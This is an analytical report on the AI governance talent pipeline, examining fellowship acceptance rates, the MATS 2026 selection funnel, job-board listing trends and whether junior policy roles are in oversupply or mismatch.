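# Junior AI governance trainees and the shortage of entry-level policy roles

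## How do people enter AI governance, and what would count as an oversupply?

AI governance is work on the laws, institutions, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The small professional community that uses this name works mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that acts against its operators' wishes. In the related field of AI evaluation, staff test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour so that developers or governments can act on the results. Since 2023 many programmes have begun to train people for both kinds of work, and since 2024 people in the field have argued over whether there are enough jobs for those who finish. Some say there is an oversupply of juniors, while some employers and career advisers describe a shortage of qualified people.

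### What junior staff do, and for whom

Junior posts at think tanks largely involve supporting more senior staff. *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, a job advert from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offered three years on a project about the risks of advanced AI. The person hired would review literature, help with citations and co-write papers, but also book travel, compile expense reports, run events and write reports to donors. The assistant grade requires at least a bachelor's degree, while the associate grade requires two to three years of relevant work. A later CNAS advert under the same title, for a project on countries' efforts to control their own AI, lists much the same duties plus field research abroad. Some entry posts are almost entirely support. *Program Assistant, Artificial Intelligence*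 (McBrien, 2026) advertised a job helping with the daily running of the AI research programme at Lawfare, a publisher on law and national security.

Governments hire for evaluation as well as policy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the cyber abilities of leading models before their release, and its staff built RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself across the internet on its own, according to AISI's *Strategy and Delivery Adviser, Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team*. AISI's *Research Assistant*, a 2026 advert, offers £65,000 to £75,000 a year for a six-month job helping to design and run experiments on how AI systems influence people's attitudes and behaviour. AISI considered the job suitable for people fresh from a master's degree or early in a doctorate, but the required skills include strong coding, advanced statistical modelling and experience of running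 experiments on people. AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advertises a non-research post on related work that pays £44,620 to £52,090. The adviser arranges ethical and legal approvals, keeps projects on time and briefs officials, and AISI asks for certain aptitudes rather than a particular CV.

The word "junior" can be misleading. RAND, a large American policy research organisation, used the title "associate" for the lowest grade in its *AI Policy Research Resident*, but required a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. Someone who had just finished a bachelor's degree would not usually have qualified.

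The remaining employers include independent auditors, AI companies and advocacy groups. *Technical governance*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names METR as a leading auditor of dangerous capabilities and the Secure AI Project as a group campaigning for enforceable safety rules in the US states and in Congress. AI companies have their own policy, evaluation and security teams. State governments have also begun to take people. A listing on the Effective Altruism opportunities board offered $90,000 to $110,000 for a full-time placement in California's Department of Technology from May 2026 to June 2027. Most US federal roles require citizenship, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, but many think tanks accept foreigners.

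### A separate field with the same name

A bank that checks its loan-scoring software against the EU's AI Act also does "AI governance". In *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, LaLonde and Kanthasamy use the term for the internal guidelines and practices that organisations follow to develop, deploy or use AI responsibly. The report's publisher, the IAPP, is a professional association that developed around privacy work, and its *Certification* page lists an AI governance credential, the AIGP, for professionals "in all industries".

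This corporate field is wide and seems to need more staff. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. In the sample, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, and only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no more staff within a year. But privacy teams and legal or compliance teams were most often in charge of the work (22% each), and the aim was to let firms use AI at scale without breaking the law. The survey also dates from spring 2024, and people who answer a governance survey are more likely than most to have a governance programme. It is of little use for judging the prospects of a newcomer with a paper on international AI treaties. Anyone who cites a boom in "AI governance jobs" as evidence against an oversupply needs to say which field the jobs are in.

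### From a free course to a paid post

The usual way into the smaller field has four steps, though many people skip some. The first is an introductory course. BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, offers a free online course called *Frontier AI Governance*, which takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour small-group discussion. Applicants need no technical background. BlueDot tells them that the course does not cover corporate compliance or include a research placement.

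The next step is a part-time project with a mentor. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three months of remote work, usually 5 to 20 hours a week. Undergraduates and working professionals can apply, and they can take part without leaving their course or job. Its organisers announced more than 130 projects in *SPAR Spring 2026*, about 45 of them on policy and governance, according to a notice with the same title on another forum.

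The third step is a fellowship, a fixed-term training post with a mentor and a project. Fellowships usually last about three months and are often paid. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a typical one. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, the programme runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027, and the institute expects to take up to 45 people. Everyone spends the first two weeks together in Washington, then works the other ten from Washington, London or home. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, with $3,000 more for those based in Washington or London. Applicants submit an initial application, then complete a written task, a short recorded interview and a live interview. Mentors have the final say on whom they supervise.

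IAPS splits its fellows into two tracks. On the research track, a fellow agrees on a question with a supervisor, does most of the analysis and writing, and should end with something publishable. The applied track is for practical policy work. Earlier fellows have run workshops, helped to assess grant applications and worked on policy memos. IAPS recommends this track to people from government, operations or grantmaking, and to researchers who want to leave research. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, divides its fellowship the same way and pays £12,000 for three months.

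The fourth step is a job. IAPS lists employers that have taken on its former fellows, including RAND and the Future of Life Institute, but does not report what share of fellows found work. In such material, "placement" can mean either a graduate's move into a paid job or an arrangement like California's, in which the programme itself puts someone in a host office for a year.

An applicant rejected by some 20 organisations drew this route in 2026 as a "readiness grid". Its columns separate technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work such as operations and communications. Its rows begin with things anyone can start this week, such as answering a government consultation (stage 0), followed by introductory courses (stage 1), first mentored projects (stage 2) and the most competitive programmes (stage 3). In the policy column, BlueDot's course is at stage 1, GovAI's fellowship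 at stage 2 and the IAPS fellowship at stage 3.

The author calls the placings rough and open to argument, and used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to fill in the boxes. One reader found it absurd to put SPAR, which is part-time, in the same box as ERA, which that reader counted among the paid full-time fellowships. The gap between GovAI and IAPS is also doubtful, since both run for three months, pay a stipend and select in several rounds. The grid roughly shows the order in which people tend to do things, but it doesn't measure how good one programme's graduates are compared with another's.

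Not everyone enters AI governance at the junior level. One former IAPS fellow had worked in national security and technology policy for more than two decades, most recently as a senior civilian official of the US Army, and is unlikely to have been competing for research assistant posts. Another had already completed MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, and would be counted twice if each programme's graduates were simply added together.

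### Four conditions under one word

People who complain of an oversupply may mean different problems, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most visible problem is crowding at the training stage, where many people apply for each place. A programme can show this with its acceptance rate, which is offers divided by applications in one round. But one person may apply to several programmes, so acceptance rates can exaggerate how many people are competing for places. A better test would combine the applicant lists of several programmes, remove duplicates, and count the people whom selectors judged good enough but turned away for lack of room. Even a large count would not measure whether graduates can find jobs. If they all found work quickly, the unmet demand for training would be a reason to open more places.

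An oversupply means that more people want a junior job, and can do one, than there are junior jobs. Showing an oversupply would require comparing the number of graduates looking for junior work in a given year with the number of junior posts that employers filled that year in the same countries. The count of graduates has to leave out people like the army official and include the MATS graduate only once. The count of posts depends on whether a RAND associate with a doctorate is a junior, and whether a six-month contract counts the same as a three-year one. Employers also hire people who never did a fellowship, so not every post goes to a fellow. If employers asked for more experience each year for the same duties, that would be an indirect sign of oversupply, because employers can be more selective when they have many candidates.

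In a **mismatch**, there are both open jobs and willing candidates, but the candidates lack what the jobs require. The 80,000 Hours guide claims this is true of technical governance, which covers matters such as chip controls and model testing, with "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them". The guide gives no count of vacancies, and 80,000 Hours exists to steer people into such careers, so the claim needs checking. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement specialists among the most sought-after people. The two accounts are compatible. If both are true, generalists who have written one good policy paper probably have the weakest prospects, and research fellowships train people to produce roughly that kind of work.

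Mismatch can also occur at the training stage. SPAR's organisers caution in *Advice for applying* that brilliant applicants may miss out because a mentor wants a particular skill, such as economics or a certain programming language. Solid evidence of mismatch in the job market would be posts that stay open for months or that employers readvertise after a failed search, together with records of why they rejected the finalists. A large number of vacancies alone would be weaker evidence, since a post may be open because the pay is low or the hiring manager is busy.

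The last condition is a **temporary queue**, in which graduates wait but most of them find work. It can look the same as a true surplus in a count taken on a single day. To use invented figures, suppose 120 people finish fellowships each year and all find work after an average search of six months. On any given day, about 60 are looking (120 × ½ year). Now suppose instead that employers hire only 100 of the 120, who start at once, and the other 20 keep looking. The number looking grows by 20 a year and also reaches 60 after three years.

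Telling them apart requires following the same graduates for a year or two and recording who has a paid post in the field, who is still looking and who has given up. The length of each post also matters. AISI's research assistant contract lasts six months, and RAND's *AI Evaluations Research Associate* was initially a one-year appointment, so a graduate who counts as a success can be looking for work again within a year.

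Fellowship extensions can hide part of the wait for a job. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. IAPS does not give the reasons, but some fellows may have been waiting for a job to start and others may have had a report to finish. If many were waiting, a count of jobless graduates on the official closing date would miss them because they were still officially fellows.

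## How many people apply, and what does a low acceptance rate show?

Oversupply is easiest to document at the training stage, because some programmes publish how many people apply. GovAI reports the largest number. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. GovAI hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, which it calls a 125% increase, implying 36 in 2024. Both years had about four fellows per 1,000 applications.

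The acceptance rate is uncertain. The director's note in the same report gives the number of fellows as 74, and GovAI does not explain the difference. The application figures appear in a paragraph about the seasonal fellowships, but GovAI calls them only "our application numbers", which might include applications for its one-year research posts and its part-time policy course. Adding the 15 people in those posts and the 16 who finished the course would raise the rate to about 0.6%. GovAI also ran three fellowship rounds in 2025 and two in 2024, and it probably counted people once for each round they applied to. If people applied in the same year as the fellowships took place, applications per round rose from about 4,850 to 6,000, or 24%, far less than the near-doubling in the headline.

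Other programmes report higher rates. Pivotal says its nine-week research fellowship in London usually accepts around 3% of applicants, and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. Its summer 2026 round had about 25 places, which at 3% implies about 800 applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%, based on Zurek's own unpublished research. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme, accepted about 18% in autumn 2025, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), a blog post by an applicant who gives no source for the figure.

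Rates this low also occur in neighbouring fields. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* reports over 800 applications for nine places to write about technology and democracy. Harris School of Public Policy's *Fifteen Elite Students Selected Inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026) reports that an 11-month programme for graduates with quantitative training chose 15 of nearly 800 applicants in its first year. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) shows somewhat better odds for a doctoral scheme, with 240 applications for 14 fellowships, up 35% on 2025. These few cases suggest that 1% or 2% is an ordinary rate for a well-advertised public policy fellowship, so it is not good evidence of a glut of trained people.

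The best-documented application round is summer 2026 at MATS, which takes people working on policy as well as technical researchers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers.

| Programme | Round | Applications | Fellows or offers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 2024 | 9,700 | 36 fellows | 0.4% |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 2025 | 18,000 | 81 fellows | 0.5% |
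| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | No count | About 25 places | Usually about 3% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2026 | 240 | 14 fellows | 5.8% |
| Tech Policy Press | 2025 | Over 800 | 9 fellows | About 1% |
| Harris School of Public Policy | 2026 | Nearly 800 | 15 fellows | Just under 2% |

Most of these rates count fellows rather than offers. Since some people turn offers down, the true acceptance rates would be a little higher.

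### What happened to 2,203 applications

The MATS analysis is unsigned. It is one of a set of 31, whose summary, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026. The set draws on application records, mentors' evaluations and a survey of former fellows, and ends with recommendations for the autumn 2026 round. Only someone with access to MATS's internal data could have produced it, so the figures are first-hand. But it seems to be a working document for the programme's staff, with notes on software faults left in, and the figures may not have been checked as carefully as those in an annual report.

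Selection had three stages. At stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and selected the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. At stage 2, a language model graded the remaining applications against scoring guides. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. This stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants. The other 804 reached stage 3, where they applied to particular mentors.

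Mentors gave 519 of the 804 a work test or some other serious look, and ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so two in three of the people ranked by at least one mentor got an offer. The 63 are the closest thing the field has to a public count of good candidates turned away for lack of room. That count is probably too low, because a mentor with one place to fill has little reason to rank a tenth good candidate.

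The analysis also breaks the numbers down by track.

| Track ticked | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offers as share of applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

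MATS counts an offer under every track the applicant ticked, so its figures of 17 offers for policy and 20 for technical governance don't show how many fellowships it awarded in those fields. Someone who ticked both Empirical and Policy and Strategy, and then got an offer from a mentor who runs experiments, would be counted among the 17. Applicants could tick several tracks, so the rows add up to 3,465 applications and 186 offers, well above the true totals.

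Comparing people who ticked Empirical with those who did not avoids the overlap. Of the 1,683 who ticked it, 107 (6.4%) received offers, compared with 19 (3.7%) of the 520 who did not. Those 19 include everyone admitted with an interest only in governance, but also anyone admitted who ticked only Theory or Compute Infrastructure. MATS therefore admitted at most 19 people interested only in governance that summer, and perhaps far fewer.

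About 45% of applicants who ticked Policy and Strategy reached stage 3, compared with 38% of those who ticked Empirical. After meeting the mentors, 8% of the policy group got offers, compared with 17% of the empirical group. The policy candidates may have been weaker, or there may have been too few policy mentors.

### Has it become harder to get in?

MATS's organisers report that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who submitted the first form; among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. The summer 2026 rate, also counted from the first form, was 5.7%, a small rise on the closest comparison available. But MATS reorganised its selection between the two rounds, and the two counts may differ in unexplained ways.

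One of Pivotal's organisers has guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes stayed largely constant over about two years because places grew along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The GovAI figures fit this guess, since fellows and applications both roughly doubled. The long fall in MATS's acceptance rate doesn't contradict it, because much of that fall probably happened while the programme was new and becoming known. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people, but the acceptance rate can't be calculated without an applicant count.

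When more people apply, the number of unsuccessful applicants rises even if the acceptance rate stays the same. GovAI had about 9,660 unsuccessful applications in 2024 and about 17,920 in 2025, though its acceptance rate did not fall.

A falling acceptance rate also does not prove that the people who get in are better. In a public argument about MATS, a critic claimed that the typical participant had become weaker as the programme grew, and that many could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. One of the organisers replied that the acceptance rate had fallen, and that technical ability and mentors' ratings had gone up. The critic answered that he would expect the rate to fall if more people were learning to write the kind of application that MATS rewards. Someone else in the argument noted that the rate is evidence about quality only with several further assumptions.

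The internal analysis supports neither side. According to MATS, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four rounds before summer 2026, and the share of fellows they rated highly stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. However, the mentors changed from round to round and may have judged each cohort against their expectations at the time. The ratings also measure research performance, whereas the critic was mostly worried about understanding of the danger.

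### Cheap applications and repeat applicants

Acceptance rates are low partly because applying takes little time. Pivotal shortened its form for summer 2026, so most people should need less than an hour for the main part and 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose. It also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it later accepts. Such steps bring in good people who would not otherwise have applied, but they also lower the acceptance rate.

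Pivotal's organisers have also published a calculator for people put off by the odds of getting a place, which they estimated at 3.5%. One of their invented examples is an undergraduate who thinks the chance is 2%. Applying takes four hours, valued at £20 an hour, so it costs £80. The fellowship pays £7,500, the student would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work, and the student values the career benefits at £8,000. A place is worth a net £12,500, so a 2% chance of one is worth £250. Adding £10 for what the student learns by applying and subtracting the £80 cost leaves an expected gain of £180.

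On the same figures, applying is worthwhile for the student whenever the chance of acceptance is above about 0.6% (£70 ÷ £12,500). The £8,000 is clearly uncertain, but applying would still be marginally worthwhile without it, since 2% of £4,500 is £90. If many students reason this way, a paid fellowship can attract 100 or more applications per place whatever the state of the job market. A commenter on the calculator objected that the odds are probably very uneven, and that a few applicants have a good chance while most have almost none. If so, few applicants' real chances are close to the published rate.

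These applications take little effort, so one person can also send several. Suppose that 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and that each programme has 40 places. Every programme receives 1,000 applications and reports an acceptance rate of 4%. Together they have 200 places, so if nobody takes more than one, 200 people get in, or 20%. Each programme's acceptance rate suggests 25 candidates per place, when there are five overall.

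The 20% is an upper limit, because some people may receive more than one offer. If each programme picked its 40 at random, about 18% would receive at least one offer (1 − 0.96⁵). If all five programmes wanted the same 40 people, only 4% would receive one until those 40 declined their extra offers and the programmes went to their waiting lists. When the programmes run at different times of year, those 40 could accept all five offers.

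The yeedrag post describes a strong technical candidate's applications to seven programmes, which took about 60 hours, including 22 on MATS. MATS rejected the blogger, who received offers from SPAR, the Astra fellowship in Berkeley, and ERA, which the blogger believed made offers to about 1% of applicants. LASR invited the blogger to a final interview, which the blogger declined after accepting Astra. The later applications took less time because Astra accepted the references and coding test score from the MATS application, and other programmes asked similar enough questions that the blogger could reuse old answers. Programmes that look for similar things tend to pick the same people, so the blogger's chance of getting both the Astra and ERA offers was probably higher than the near-zero figure produced by multiplying the published rates. Successful applicants are also more likely than unsuccessful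 ones to write a post about applying.

Governance programmes show signs of the same overlap. At least six of the 27 people in IAPS's 2025 cohort had held, or were holding, a fellowship or similar post at another organisation in the field. Two of them were summer fellows at GovAI when IAPS wrote their biographies, and one had just come from Pivotal. Adding up places across these programmes would therefore count some people twice, as adding up applications would.

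People also reapply in later years. MATS reports that its returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have improved, or weaker applicants may have stopped reapplying. Either way, an applicant's chance of ever getting in is higher than the chance in one round.

### Why some places stayed empty

Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Most had plenty of applicants, yet at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. She suggests those programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements. Her evidence is thin, since she names none of the programmes, gives no numbers for them and relies on her then-unpublished research. She notes that she had been around the field for only four months.

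The idea is still plausible. IAPS will offer at most 45 places for spring 2027, and tells applicants that the exact number will depend on the composition and quality of the pool. So it is prepared to leave places empty if it doesn't find enough people it wants.

Two programmes can have the same low acceptance rate even if one lacks qualified applicants and the other lacks places. For example, a hypothetical programme with 30 places might receive 1,000 applications but find only 25 applicants who meet its standard. It would accept 2.5% of applicants and leave five places empty, so funding 30 more places would not add any trainees. Another programme might also accept 25 of 1,000 applicants, but because it has only 25 places for 300 qualified people. Funding 30 more places there would add 30 qualified trainees.

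The meaning of a low acceptance rate depends on who applied. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, by the applicant who drew the readiness grid, divides rejected people into near misses, people who need more training first, long shots, people who applied to the wrong stream or were overqualified, and people with visa, location or timing problems. It gives no shares for these groups, and the MATS figures cover only the two ends, with 212 people clearly below the minimum and 63 on the waiting list. Visa rules can shrink a governance pool a good deal. IAPS, for example, can't sponsor visas, so its Washington track is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

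Places can also go unfilled for other reasons. People with several offers turn some down, and a programme that finds out late may start its round with empty places. At the end of the yeedrag post, one person has at least two offers of full-time places and takes one. A mentor may also want a skill that none of the otherwise strong applicants has. At MATS, 330 people reached a work test or something similar but were not ranked by any mentor, and some of them would presumably have suited a mentor elsewhere.

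The selectors may also have missed good people in the pool. Zurek points out that staff who face thousands of applications have little time for each, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately. The internal analysis offers some direct evidence. Across three earlier rounds, the information MATS had from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on one automated coding test predicted fairly well who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant would have outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of the fellows' performance.

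These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Only admitted applicants have ratings, and they are more alike than the whole pool, so a test that separates strong from hopeless applicants can still look useless among the fellows. The composite score seems to work as a floor, since mentors almost never ranked applicants whose scores were in the bottom tenths of those who reached them. Near the cut-off, though, the choice is partly luck, so a programme that reports that nobody else met its standard has probably rejected some people who did.

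A few governance programmes had spare places, while MATS had a waiting list that included people interested in governance. Mentors ranked 30 of the applicants who ticked Policy and Strategy, and 13 of those 30 got no offer. Some of the 13 may have impressed a technical mentor rather than a policy one, and some may have got a place later when someone else declined. If the rest were good governance candidates, Zurek's explanation is incomplete, because people who met a demanding standard were available and the programmes with room did not take them, perhaps because they never applied there.

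## Did training places grow faster than junior jobs?

Training places probably grew faster than job openings between 2024 and 2025. GovAI and Pivotal, the two programmes with figures for both years, grew from a combined 51 places to 119, while AI listings on a popular job board seem to have risen by less than a fifth. But those listings cover every level of seniority and many kinds of AI safety work. Zurek looked for public information on hiring at governance organisations in April 2026 for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* and found almost none, so the evidence on junior governance posts is mostly indirect.

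### How many people finish training

Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. She probably took the range from the organisers of a new residency for programme managers and operations staff, who had published it earlier that spring. They counted about 20 research fellowships and drew on two years of running training programmes and some 30 conversations with senior people in the field. They didn't list the programmes or give a figure for each, so outsiders can't check the total.

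The range implies an average of 100 to 125 fellows per programme, which is more than most full-time programmes take, including Pivotal and GovAI. MATS is larger and is moving to three rounds a year, with its first autumn round scheduled for September to December 2026. If every round matched the summer round's 126 offers, MATS would train up to about 380 people a year. Even so, the total is hard to reach without part-time remote programmes. SPAR announced more than 130 projects for spring 2026, so two people per project would make more than 260 trainees in one round. A total that includes SPAR counts a student working five hours a week the same as someone who left a job for three months.

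Zurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships for governance alone. She gave a range because some programmes have governance mentors only in some rounds, and others combine governance with another subject. Her best guess for the number of people who finish them each year was "in the mid-hundreds". A rough check makes that plausible. GovAI and IAPS together expected about 130 fellows in 2026. If the other 13 to 18 programmes averaged 20 to 25 people each, the total would be about 390 to 580.

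Adding the governance graduates to the 2,000 to 2,500 would be a mistake, because the residency's organisers used that range for technical and policy fellowships together, although Zurek uses it in a passage on technical research. The organisers counted fellowships for non-research work separately, and found about seven, with around 300 fellows in 2026.

### Growth inside the programmes

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
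|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 36 | 81 | About 100 planned | No total yet |
| Pivotal | 15 | 38 | About 25 in the summer round | No figure |
| IAPS | No figure | 27 | 28 | Up to 45 in the spring round |

GovAI's extra round in 2025 was its first in Washington and started in October. GovAI then planned slightly bigger London groups and a larger Washington group to run alongside London's in summer 2026. This would raise the total number of fellows by nearly 25%, to about 100. Applications later opened for a Washington round from January to April 2027. The Washington stipend has risen from $18,000 (GovAI, *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, 2025) to $21,000 (GovAI, *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, 2026).

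IAPS expanded later. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, one more than the 2025 list, so the 45 planned for spring 2027 would be a rise of about 60%. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports 29 fellows chosen from over 5,600 applicants (about 0.5%). The 29 could be either cohort, if one or two people dropped out.

Both organisations train far more people than they hire. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and GovAI planned to add another 25% to 50% in 2026, or roughly four to eight people. IAPS took on 10 staff in 2025 across research, policy and operations. Both train people largely for other employers, so the gap between training and hiring doesn't show a shortage of jobs. Training also creates a few jobs. In 2025 GovAI hired a coordinator for the Washington fellowship and two research management associates for its British programmes.

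Many of the people who finish a fellowship are not looking for a junior job. Ten of the 28 IAPS fellows in 2026 were senior fellows, including a Marine Corps pilot, an associate professor in Texas and a German local politician with over a decade of experience. Ten of the other 18 were still students when IAPS published their biographies, including one in the second year of a bachelor's degree. At least three more had jobs elsewhere. That leaves at most five who were neither senior fellows, students nor already employed, though some of the students were probably about to finish their degrees, and some of those with jobs would have moved for the right offer.

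At least five of the 28 had also held a fellowship or similar research post at another programme in the field, about the same share as in 2025. IAPS attracts older and more experienced people than some programmes, so its cohort is not typical, but it shows that the number of graduates a year can be much larger than the number of new job-seekers. GovAI has also planned some training specifically for people who already have jobs, including a part-time policy course in autumn 2026 for congressional and executive staff and think tank researchers.

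### Listings on the job board

The longest public record of demand comes from the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Listings climbed through 2023, levelled off in 2024, and reached a new high in January 2025.

A later dataset allows a rough estimate for the following year. A researcher analysed 3,654 listings for AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. At the published monthly averages, about 1,865 of them would have appeared by the end of 2024. That leaves about 1,790 for the next 14 months, or about 125 a month, which is 19% more than the monthly average in 2024.

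The true increase may be a little smaller. Listings rose during 2023, so the months after mid-March were probably above that year's average, which would leave fewer listings for 2025. The estimate would also be wrong if the two counts defined an AI job differently. But unless the definitions differ a great deal, listings grew much more slowly after 2024 than the year before, while GovAI and Pivotal more than doubled their places.

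Some of the growth in 2023 may reflect a change in what staff were looking for. Listings that asked for policy skills rose after the middle of that year, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its ranking of careers. Its staff also say they have got better at finding jobs over the years. In July 2026 the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), because its staff had concluded from recent AI models that work on AI now matters much more. That will raise AI's share of the board even if employers hire nobody extra, and it may raise the number of AI listings if staff use the time saved to search for AI jobs.

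Most of the AI jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board in 2023 and 2024 were for people with some experience. The two largest groups, which also grew the most, were junior jobs, which 80,000 Hours defines as needing one to four years of experience, and mid-career jobs, which need five to nine. There were fewer entry-level jobs, and the staff advised readers without experience to expect to build skills elsewhere before applying for most of the listings. So the number of junior jobs did grow, but some were closed to people who had just finished a degree and a three-month fellowship.

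### Who was asking for policy skills

The board's staff included policy among the skills for 890 of the 3,654 listings (24.4%). That is about 297 a year, across all levels of seniority. Almost half of the 890 also included research skills. The researcher sorted some of the employers by type, and the remainder is calculated by subtraction.

| Employer | Listings, March 2023 to March 2026 | Asking for policy skills | Policy listings a year |
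|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 84 | 28 |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 128 | 43 |
| Nonprofits (53 organisations) | 440 | 131 | 44 |
| Large AI companies | 645 | 90 | 30 |
| Universities | 229 | 51 | 17 |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 406 | 135 |
| All | 3,654 | 890 | 297 |

The large unclassified group consists of organisations the researcher could not easily place, including many small companies. AI companies asked for information security in nearly half of their listings and for policy in only 14%. Even if these companies are recruiting heavily for safety, few of those jobs are likely to suit a governance graduate.

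Even if all 297 policy listings a year were open to new fellowship graduates, there would still be fewer listings than the mid-hundreds of graduates Zurek estimated. Many listings ask for at least five years' experience, so the number open to juniors is smaller, and may be half that or less.

### What a job board misses and what it counts twice

Job listings miss some jobs because some employers fill posts without advertising or advertise only on their own sites. 80,000 Hours often hears from organisations that want people with decades of experience but don't post those jobs publicly. Its staff also think that, because it is a nonprofit, they have a better view of other nonprofits than of governments or companies.

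Unadvertised hiring can help former fellows. GovAI gave three of its former research scholars more permanent posts in 2025, and IAPS names a former fellow who is now a researcher there. Neither organisation needed a public advert to find these people. If this is common, a job board understates the number of jobs open to former fellows, and a newcomer without a fellowship would never hear of some of the posts.

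Other errors push the count up. An employer may advertise the same vacancy again after a failed search, and some listings only invite people to express interest in case a job comes up. A few may be for volunteers. The researcher expected none of this to matter much, but had no way to check how often it happened. The count can also be too low because one advert can be for several posts, as might happen at a fast-growing institute.

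Repeat adverts also affect the growth rate. If employers find jobs harder to fill, they will readvertise more, and listings will rise even if the number of jobs stays the same. Listings on a job board could grow in a year when employers hired fewer people.

Job boards can also list training places as jobs. A public list of AI safety openings from spring 2026 includes a research fellowship at the University of Chicago and the summer programme of LASR, a London research group, both marked as entry-level, alongside a full-time junior associate post at the AI Policy Network in Washington. Counting every entry-level item on such a list as a job would mix some of the supply of trainees with the demand for them. If the 80,000 Hours data also include fellowships, some of the growth in listings comes from the growth in programmes, and the gap between training places and real jobs is wider than it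 looks.

### One day's vacancies

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) is a much smaller count, but it doesn't depend on the judgement of a job board's staff. It covers all 69 roles in the public hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff. Only four roles (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, because the title contained a word like "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for two years' experience or less. Only 11 roles stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

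The titles of the remaining 33 or so roles don't indicate seniority. If a third of them were in practice open to newcomers, the share would be about 22% rather than 6%. The 6% could also be too high, because "fellow" can mark a training post and one or more of the four roles may have been fellowships. The compiler accepts that the 11 stated minimums are too few to infer much about the rest.

The compiler suggests that the true picture is worse for newcomers, because organisations often fill senior jobs without advertising them. Counting those jobs would lower the share of jobs that are junior but not the number of junior jobs, which is what matters to someone looking for one.

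Much of the apparent contradiction between this count and the job board, where junior jobs were one of the two largest groups, comes from different definitions. A post that requires four years' experience is junior on the 80,000 Hours scale but falls outside the snapshot's early-career group.

A single-day count also overstates the share of jobs that take a long time to fill. If an organisation advertises six senior posts a year, each open for six months, and 12 junior posts, each open for one month, then three senior posts and one junior post are open on an average day. A snapshot would show 75% senior roles, although two-thirds of the year's vacancies were junior. Junior jobs that draw hundreds of applicants probably close sooner than searches for a director. But the snapshot covers eight organisations across AI safety, some of which may do no governance work, so correcting for how long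 posts stay open would still not give a figure for governance.

### How many people work in the field

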